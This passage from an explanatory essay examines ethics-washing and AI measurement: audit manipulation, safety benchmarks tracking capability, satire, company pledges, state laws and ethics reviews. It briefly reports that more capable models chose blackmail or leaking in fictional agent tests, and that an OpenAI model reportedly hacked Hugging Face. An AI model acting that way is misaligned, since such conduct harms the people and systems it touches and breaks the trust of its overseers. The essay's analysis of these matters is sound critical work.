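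A company could also change the decisions themselves while an auditor is watching. To hide the bank's unfairness this way, it would have to change 20 answers in an audit with 100 women, but only four in an audit with 20. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows more generally that the number of changes depends on the unfairness to be hidden and the size of the smallest group. The chance of catching the company rises with the number of answers it changes and the number the auditor verifies. If it changed 5% of its answers and every check of a changed answer exposed it, 20 random checks would catch it about 64% of the time, and 60 checks about 95%.

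*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its model of an audit, that an auditor cannot detect fairwashing without an outside reference to compare the company's answers with, and proposes using a second, trusted source of data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand more advanced manipulation as a problem that is still open. It also points out that laws and public opinion give companies reasons to appear fair, which they may be able to do without being fair.

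### When a safety score measures ability

A benchmark can mislead without anyone manipulating it. If a larger model scores better on a "safety" benchmark only because it answers questions better, its developer can present an ordinary gain in ability as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this could happen.

They first gave each model a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. For 26 chat models, this combination captured 70.8% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This correlation is 1 if two scores rank the models in the same order, −1 if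 the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Here is a small invented example with two ability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Maths | Science | Capability score | Avoiding false beliefs | Resisting misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | −1.66 | 31 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 30 | −1.27 | 38 | 52 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 0.20 | 36 | 81 |
| D | 70 | 55 | 0.59 | 52 | 48 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 2.15 | 60 | 66 |

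The method gives the two ability tests equal weight because there are only two. The models rank in nearly the same order on the test of false beliefs as on the capability score, with only B and C swapped, and the correlation between the two is 0.9. The correlation between resisting misuse and the capability score is −0.3. A developer who replaced model A with model E could report that its score for avoiding false beliefs had nearly doubled, even if nobody had worked on that problem.

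Ren and colleagues found that around half of the real safety benchmarks correlated highly with the capability score. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. Both figures are close to the correlation expected for a typical ability test, which is about 0.84 because the capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the ability tests.

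By contrast, scores on two tests of social bias had correlations of about 0.3 with model capability. The correlations were between −0.28 and −0.43 for three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. More capable models also tended to do worse at avoiding sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear (−0.67), and on a benchmark that penalizes knowledge useful for making biological weapons (−0.88).

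The choice of formula can make a measure misleading. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone. A developer who improved only a model's accuracy could therefore report better "calibration" by using the Brier score.

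Explaining what a benchmark is for doesn't prevent this kind of misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses ambiguous questions to test whether a model relies on stereotypes. For comparison, it also includes clear questions, which the text answers. Scores on the clear questions mostly reflect general ability (a correlation of 0.77), but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless used them as a measure of safety.

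They suggest that safetywashing happens because companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and people assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research. These explanations are plausible, but the correlations are evidence about the benchmarks and don't show people's motives.

### What the correlations leave open

A more capable model may be safer in some respects. If a medical chatbot repeats fewer misconceptions, its users benefit whether the improvement came from a safety technique or from more training data. A benchmark's high correlation with capability is a reason to doubt that safety research caused the improvement, but not that the improvement is real. Ren and colleagues accept that capability gains may fix some safety problems, and want researchers to concentrate on the ones that will remain. They also say these gains don't make models safer overall, since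 the same models may know more about weapons.

The correlations also can't show what caused the gains. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's own post about the paper, pointed out that newer models may be more capable and also have had more safety work, in which case the two scores would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. The reader added that if developers start removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the negative correlation for weapons could become positive. A co-author of the paper agreed that the correlations aren't causal and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which safety problems will persist.

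A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. The finding that around half of the benchmarks mostly track ability also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Scores on such questions naturally rise with ability.

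Later tests suggest that capability and safe behaviour are often only loosely related. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on several benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools). Across 21 models, more capable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety). When the team expanded the comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, though the change could be due to chance. Models with similar capability also differed in safety between developers, so the safety scores weren't just measuring capability.

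A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used, tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the second-lowest score on GPQA and the highest safety score on AgentHarm. The safety score doesn't distinguish the model's refusals from its failed attempts.

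### The Mulching Proposal

Even an accurate measure can distract people from what a system is for. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes this point through a satire about a company that turns old people into food. An algorithm identifies people over 60 with few social connections, and drones collect them. The narrators, researchers working with the company, set out to make the system fair, accountable and transparent.

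The company first finds that its algorithm is biased. It selects 44.6% of cisgender white men for mulching, but only 11.2% of cisgender African-American women and 0.8% of Native American trans women. After the company collects more data, the rates for all groups are between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for cisgender white men is still 44.6%, so the company has removed most of the bias by mulching far more people from the other groups.

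For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company offers them a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables the algorithm considered and the person's score on each.

The joke about fairness works because demographic parity only compares groups, so a company can satisfy it by killing 1% of each group or 50% of each group. The joke about accountability is less fair, because the paper defines accountable systems as "answerable to the people subject to them", and ten seconds with a drone hardly meets that definition. If the victims had any real power over the company, they would presumably shut it down. But a stricter measure of group fairness wouldn't save them, since it would still only compare how the company treats each group.

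The satire shows that passing an audit for bias can't establish that a system should exist, because a bias audit doesn't examine that question. Satire isn't evidence, though, that real audits go this way. Near the end, before eating the product, the narrators admit that critics might accuse them of treating ethics as "a series of heuristic checkboxes".

Keyes and Hutson returned to the joke with three new co-authors in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a paper about language models. This time the company adapts its choice of victims to each community's values and certifies the results with a benchmark called MulchBench. The narrators concede that the benchmark "does not measure moral correctness; however, it is widely used". In a serious footnote, the authors write that they don't think all work on aligning AI with human values is evil, but they doubt that treating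 values as a technical problem is enough.

### Numbers that others can check

The best defence of measurement is that others can check a published measure and show it is wrong. Wang and colleagues did this with R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records it catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" is right 52.7% of the time and catches every unsafe record. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690, which beats five of the 21 real models.

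Wang and colleagues also corrected an earlier result of their own. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge had tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was only 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so the original result could easily have been due to chance.

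They could do all this because R-Judge's records and scoring code were available. Ren and colleagues' criticism of safety benchmarks likewise depended on having scores to compare. A statement like "We take these concerns seriously" can't be checked this way. Fairwashing is most effective when the company keeps its model and its decisions private. A flawed number is therefore more useful than a vague assurance, provided that its publisher releases enough to check it and someone does.

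Publishers can also make the limits of a measure easier to see. Ren and colleagues want them to report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu and four colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist for designing such benchmarks. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting a model's correct and incorrect answers separately for safe and unsafe cases, which would expose a program that always answers "unsafe".

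The mood team could follow this advice by publishing its error rates for each accent, along with the test recordings if the callers agreed. A critic in Glasgow could then check the figure for Scottish callers and perhaps prove it wrong. If she thought insurers shouldn't score anyone's mood, however accurately, she would need a different argument.

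## What do companies gain from ethics language, and what happens when a commitment becomes costly?

Critics usually allege that ethics language brings companies a better reputation, easier recruitment, influence over research and softer regulation. Green (2021) argues in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that technology companies use it to defuse criticism and resist government without committing themselves to ethical behaviour.

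The reputational motive is the easiest to document because companies admit to it. Green notes that Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have both said in official filings that products people consider unethical could harm their reputations and finances. This motive is legitimate, since a company that fears a scandal has a good reason to fix its products, but improving its image may cost less. Green cites an ethnographic study of Silicon Valley, which found that showing off how seriously a company took ethics had become a more important sign of ethical practice than "real changes to a product".

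Evidence about recruitment comes mostly from outside AI. Vanessa Burbano (2016) ran field experiments on two online labour marketplaces and found that people asked for less pay after reading about an employer's social responsibility. AI companies also need to keep their staff. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract for software to analyse US military drone footage, and some resigned. The project could have led to defence contracts worth billions of dollars, so Google had to weigh that revenue against the risk of losing engineers.

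Softer regulation would be the most serious of these gains, but it is hard to prove that ethics language causes it, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without that language.

### The European expert group

Metzinger belonged to the group that drafted the European Commission's ethics guidelines, which he called "lukewarm". In a 2019 op-ed, he wrote that he and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando, had spent months drawing up "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, gently asked whether they could remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and some other members then insisted on removing "red lines" too, and the published guidelines use the phrase "critical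 concerns" instead.

When a red line against governments scoring their citizens is reworded as a concern, a government can share the concern and keep scoring its citizens, which would plainly have crossed the red line.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who also belonged to the group, was much more positive. He wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that the guidelines provided a clear benchmark for evaluating the responsible development of AI. The two accounts are compatible, because Metzinger was comparing the guidelines with an earlier draft and still thought they were the best in the world.

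Later events don't fit the strongest version of Metzinger's complaint, because the ethics debate may have delayed legislation but clearly didn't prevent it. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some forms of social scoring. One of the lost red lines therefore became law, though the other did not, since the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

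### Google's external council

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018 in response to backlash over Project Maven, according to 9to5Google (2019). It also set up an internal "responsible innovation team" to handle everyday questions, with senior experts and a council of executives for harder ones. On 26 March 2019 it announced an outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) lists eight members, including Floridi. They were to meet four times that year to discuss topics such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Google (2019) described the council's job as providing "a diverse set of perspectives to inform our work", a role that gave it no power over any product.

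Most of the objections were about who was on the council. Fortune (2019) reported that employees had written an open letter demanding the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, whose views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". They argued that the harms of AI follow historical patterns of discrimination, and that representatives of vulnerable communities should be at the centre of decisions (extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*). A defender of the appointment had cited "diversity of thought", which the employees called "a weaponization of the language of diversity" in a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2019).

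Critics also saw a conflict of interest in the appointment of Dyan Gibbens, whose drone company had worked with the US military. Android Authority reports that privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti left the council after four days, saying it wasn't "the right forum" for him. Almost a thousand people had signed the letter by 1 April, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Common Dreams (2019) gives later totals of nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying it couldn't "function as we wanted".

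The people involved disagreed about what was lost in the closure. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) complained of hostile treatment. Floridi had publicly called her appointment "a grave error" but had not resigned. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher, welcomed the closure and praised colleagues who had rejected "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry".

The fullest defence came from another member, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson. *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) reports that the council was due to spend an entire day, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from its members, testing a draft policy on face recognition. Bryson thought Google had deliberately chosen outspoken people who would disagree with it, and that the staff she spoke to were "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. She also pointed out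 that the council was not an ethics board and was never meant to have "executive control". In her view, its closure left everyone less safe, including the communities the protesters wanted to protect.

MIT Technology Review wrote that Google meant the council to help its public image, while Bryson described a council with real work to do. Both may be right. The council never met, so nobody can say whether Google would have taken its advice. A meeting would have let outsiders compare Google's face recognition policy before and after, provided that Google published both versions. The council brought Google far more criticism than praise.

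### "Ethics" and "safety" in OpenAI's public language

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, the January 2026 case study, tracked the vocabulary of a single company for almost a decade. The researchers collected 424 articles that OpenAI had posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, counted words in them by year, and read closely those that mentioned ethics. Here are some of the totals:

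| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |

Only 16 of the articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. The article that used it most was about a new compliance officer, whose previous job had "ethics" in its title. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180 (17.2%). Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

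The yearly figures are totals, not rates, so they would rise if OpenAI published more. The rows may also be counted differently. The figures for "ethics" across all years add up to 16, the same as the number of articles, even though five articles used such words more than once. But this can't explain a gap as large as that between 7 and 687. Words also change meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017 mainly because, in reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its actions.

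The researchers conclude that their results "identified significant ethics washing". That goes well beyond the evidence, because they counted words and didn't measure conduct. They say future research should examine how OpenAI's statements correspond to its technical practices. The accusation is also odd because OpenAI hardly uses the word "ethics". It could be using "safety" to gain the same credit, or it could prefer that word because its engineers can test for particular dangers. The study does support the narrower claim that OpenAI talks to the public about safety and risk much more than about ethics.

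Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times report based on OpenAI emails. According to the report, the company ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If the report is right, this conduct is better evidence about OpenAI's commitment to safety than repeated use of the word.

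### When the wording changes

Companies sometimes revise a commitment when keeping it would lose them business. In Google's 2018 principles, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google would continue to work with the military in other areas, including search and rescue.

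The pledge seems to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said parts of the contract required government certifications it lacked, so the principles may not have been decisive.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. In the new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the revision in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. They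 gave these reasons for revising the principles as a whole and did not separately justify dropping the line about weapons.

Google's new wording rules out much less than its 2018 pledge did. Under the old principles, an employee who discovered a team building a missile guidance system could have pointed to the sentence it broke. Now she would have to argue that the project violated international law, which permits many weapons. The old wording was also specific enough that people noticed when Google removed it, whereas a promise only to be responsible could have stayed in place while the policy changed. Still, a company shouldn't have to keep a mistaken policy forever, and someone who believes that democracies need advanced weapons may see the pledge that way.

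OpenAI changed a commitment by adding a condition. Its Preparedness Framework is a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer of the most capable models tests for and what safeguards those abilities require. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI could release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

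OpenAI reasons that such a release by another developer would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and would limit what its own safeguards could achieve. Before adjusting those safeguards, OpenAI would confirm that the risk had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

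This argument has some merit, since a strict safeguard protects few people if an attacker can turn to a rival's model. But OpenAI would be judging whether to relax rules that cost it money. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its standards in turn while staying slightly above the worst. The promise to announce any change is the most useful part, because outsiders would at least know that the original commitment no longer held.

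### Voluntary pledges and the White House accord

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against these commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only slightly above half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

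A zero means the team found no public evidence that met its criteria. The company may still have guarded its weights well, and it has a legitimate reason to keep some security measures secret. The scores therefore measure how far outsiders can check the pledges, which may differ from how far companies kept them.

The White House obtained a new set of pledges on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that it contains four voluntary steps, including "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. The companies were already taking some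 of these steps or had already promised to.

President Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Promises can bind people morally without a court, but this one was hard to break because it set no dates and a company could describe almost any controls as "robust".

The companies made the accord more definite in December, after meeting the government's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold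 a meeting of an independent board committee.

These are improvements, because on 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But the deadlines are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company can also fail to hold a meeting and still truthfully say that it aimed to hold one.

Hiring an auditor doesn't ensure that a company will act on the findings. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomes outside testing but warns that it could become "a checkbox exercise". She wants common measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

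Defenders of the accord see it as what Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "a start", and its text allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the companies' race would reduce the risks. The companies' behaviour gives some grounds for both hope and suspicion. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which was a bigger sacrifice than signing the accord. It has also backed a House bill to require outside evaluators at leading AI companies, which doesn't fit the idea that companies use ethics language only to avoid regulation.

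### Legal consequences for published frameworks

Two US states have made it riskier to publish a safety framework and then ignore it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

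A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

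New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws make a framework a more credible signal than the invented impact statement, because a company that lied about following its framework would be taking a legal risk.

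The main weakness is that developers still choose much of what they promise. California specifies which subjects a framework must cover, but largely lets the company decide how much risk is too much and which safeguards are enough. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise promising less. The fines are also small. The laws' main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company may worry more about publicity, or about how investors would react to an official finding that it had misled people about safety.

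### Who pays for research on AI ethics?

Companies also pay for research on AI ethics, and some critics think they have shaped the whole field this way. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made this argument in his 2019 essay *The Invention of 'Ethical AI': How Big Tech Manipulates Academia to Avoid Regulation*. In his account, companies promoted voluntary principles and moderate laws requiring technical adjustments to head off laws that would restrict or ban a technology, and academic talk of "ethical AI" served that strategy.

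Ochigame's evidence comes largely from what he saw at one prominent lab. It is good evidence that companies wanted academic allies, but it doesn't show that they created the field of AI ethics or that its researchers were insincere. Computer scientists were publishing work on fair classification in the early 2010s, before the field became fashionable.

*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a collection that reprints Ochigame's essay, puts more of the blame on how universities are funded. The editors describe companies sponsoring conferences, forming research partnerships and sharing staff with universities, which leaves researchers "financially dependent on the organisations they seek to hold to account". They argue that this happens because governments have cut public funding. In Australia, where the editors work, the main grant for early-career researchers has had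 an average success rate of 17%. Their own project began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from a largely government-funded academy, and they admit that they had noticed AI ethics was "eminently fundable".

Public money can also pay for empty ethics work. Herzog and colleagues describe Sarah, a law professor whose story they base on a real case. She refused to advise a project on digital surveillance because she thought it conflicted with human rights, and later learned that its grant application had named her as ethics adviser anyway. She complained to the grant agency and got no reply. In a comment on their essay, the philosopher Paula Boddington recalled joining an EU-funded genomics project almost 20 years earlier. The research was already under way, and she had to spend three years inventing things to do. Both projects benefited just from listing an ethicist, so nobody needed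 to influence either woman's findings.

A funder could influence what ethicists study or what they find. The evidence about findings is strongest in medicine. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were more likely than others to report favourable results and conclusions. There is less such evidence about AI ethics, but companies can put pressure on their own employees. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research and that Gebru had resigned, but she said that the company had fired her.

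Influence over research topics is harder to see, because each study may be honest. Herzog and colleagues, who distinguish this steering from ethics-washing, warn that research on using self-driving cars accountably could crowd out the question of whether anyone needs them. Steering isn't always harmful. A company may know which problems its engineers face, and a study of those problems may be more useful than one designed by an outsider.

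Disclosing who funded a study lets readers treat its findings with more caution, but it doesn't reveal studies that nobody carried out. Herzog and colleagues therefore want universities to examine how funding shapes a field as a whole, as well as checking collaborations one by one.

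## Do codes, statements and reviews ever change what people do?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, intends its code of ethics "to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 difficult situations at work.

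Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on the ACM code. They saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards. In each situation, everyone chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. In one situation, a developer could copy the company's data to a personal hard drive and work from home, or stay late at the office. Of the 29 students who had seen the code, 27 would have stayed late, as would 32 of the 34 who hadn't. Another situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that cut their pollution only during official tests. Among professionals, 21 of the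 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that would cheat a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 50% of one group choosing an action and 77% of the other. In a situation about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of those who hadn't. But with 22 comparisons (11 situations each for students and professionals), one gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

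The comparison group had also read a sentence in favour of ethics, so the result suggests that the code added little to that sentence. It does not show whether the code or the sentence had an effect.

The participants also only said what they would do. At work, an engineer could show the code of ethics to a manager who had asked her to do something wrong, but the questionnaire did not test this. A code could also change people's answers without changing their work. McNamara and colleagues had first tried interviewing people about their own decisions, but concluded that participants might not remember those decisions or might be uncomfortable discussing them.

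Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect, including the 1998 study of business students on which they based their own. *Codes of ethics in IT* (2025) describes a larger randomised trial of 225 IT students and professionals, in which the researchers presented the ACM code in a multimedia format. It used ethical dilemmas and moral self-assessment questions, so it too measured what people say.

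McNamara and colleagues did find one difference, but it was unrelated to the code of ethics. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they had recognised any news stories. None of them would have written the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing to. This suggests that a real example might influence developers more than a list of principles, although students who follow such news may already be more careful.

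### Judging engineers by what they build

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment that examined engineers' actual work rather than their stated intentions. About 400 machine-learning engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of information found in a job application. They then applied it to 20,000 new people whose real test results the researchers knew. Most of the engineers were bootcamp students doing the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers.

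The researchers randomly gave each engineer one of the following:

- unrepresentative training data;
- representative training data;
- unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- unrepresentative data, the reminder, and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting the problem.

Unrepresentative data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when they had good data.

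The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered. It did little to reduce errors that consistently went in one direction, which were the ones engineers had been warned about. Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, though they may have been more capable to begin with. Most engineers who received the guide didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

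Of these four conditions, the reminder is most like a code of ethics or a sentence about taking bias seriously. It changed the engineers' work, which McNamara and colleagues could not show for the ACM code, but it did little to fix the problem it described. That mostly required better data, which an engineer often can't get without someone else's money or permission.

### Money that depends on a review

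Since 2020, researchers applying for certain AI grants at Stanford University have had to discuss their project's risks with a panel before receiving any money. In the US, the boards that review research on human subjects aren't supposed to consider its long-range effects on society, and they often don't review AI research at all. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues designed this process, the Ethics and Society Review, to fill that gap, and they describe its first year in *ESR* (2021).

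Applicants write at least a page about risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how they have built the principles into the research. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. At least two panel members from different fields read each proposal the funder wants to support. The panel members can approve it, ask for a response or, as a last resort, recommend against funding.

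One team wanted to develop a way to detect stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use the technology, but offered only an assurance, much like the one in the invented mood paper, that it would take user agency and privacy seriously. The panel asked which design features would address the risks. The team replied with details about protecting data, but still didn't address what might happen once someone sold the technology. It eventually promised that every paper from the project would explain its privacy protections and why they matter. Anyone can check whether the papers do so, but the promise places no obligation on employers who buy the technology.

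Another team, developing AI tutors, made promises that affected the design more directly. It agreed to assume a teacher would always be in the room and to test whether the system worked for diverse groups of students.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from 10 of the 35 seeking smaller ones. It eventually supported every project, which could mean the discussions fixed the problems or the panel was too lenient. At least one member had wanted to veto several projects.

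Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 smaller grants and heard back about 23 of them. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, rising to 67% among those whom the panel had asked for a response. All respondents were willing to go through the review again. This surprised Bernstein, who said in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he had expected complaints about red tape.

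The effect looked more modest in interviews with 16 researchers. Four named a concrete change they had made, and two of those described significant changes. One engineer's team, which had been studying well-being in buildings, was considering making privacy its main research question. Six others were too early in their work to name a change but expected the review to shape it. Five didn't think the review had changed their design, and one had already collected the data that the panel asked about.

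Researchers can easily say that a review "influenced" their project, and may feel they should say so to the university that funds them. Bernstein and colleagues point out that they didn't measure anyone's attitudes or habits beforehand, and that a few researchers had applied partly because of the review. The study had no comparison group, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. But the experience of the researcher who was too late to change her data collection is a good argument for reviewing proposals instead of finished papers, which are what the NeurIPS ethics review examines.

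The review has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that first required it, reported that in five years the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in funding. The most commonly discussed risks were bias, which came up in 80% of the institute's projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61%. These figures don't measure how often people changed their research.

Stanford HAI gives one example of researchers going beyond what the process required. A team that planned to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised that someone could use its tool to find poisons. The review panel thought the team's safeguards were too weak for a tool that was such an attractive target for misuse. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. This led the panel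 to start work on a framework for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

In *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025), members of the Stanford team and a co-author worry that such reviews could become a "perfunctory" checklist as they expand. They suggest rewarding careful researchers through promotion, or with extra grant money for expensive safeguards. They also warn that there is still no strong evidence that the older boards protect research participants, though universities have relied on them for decades.

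### Getting people to do the work

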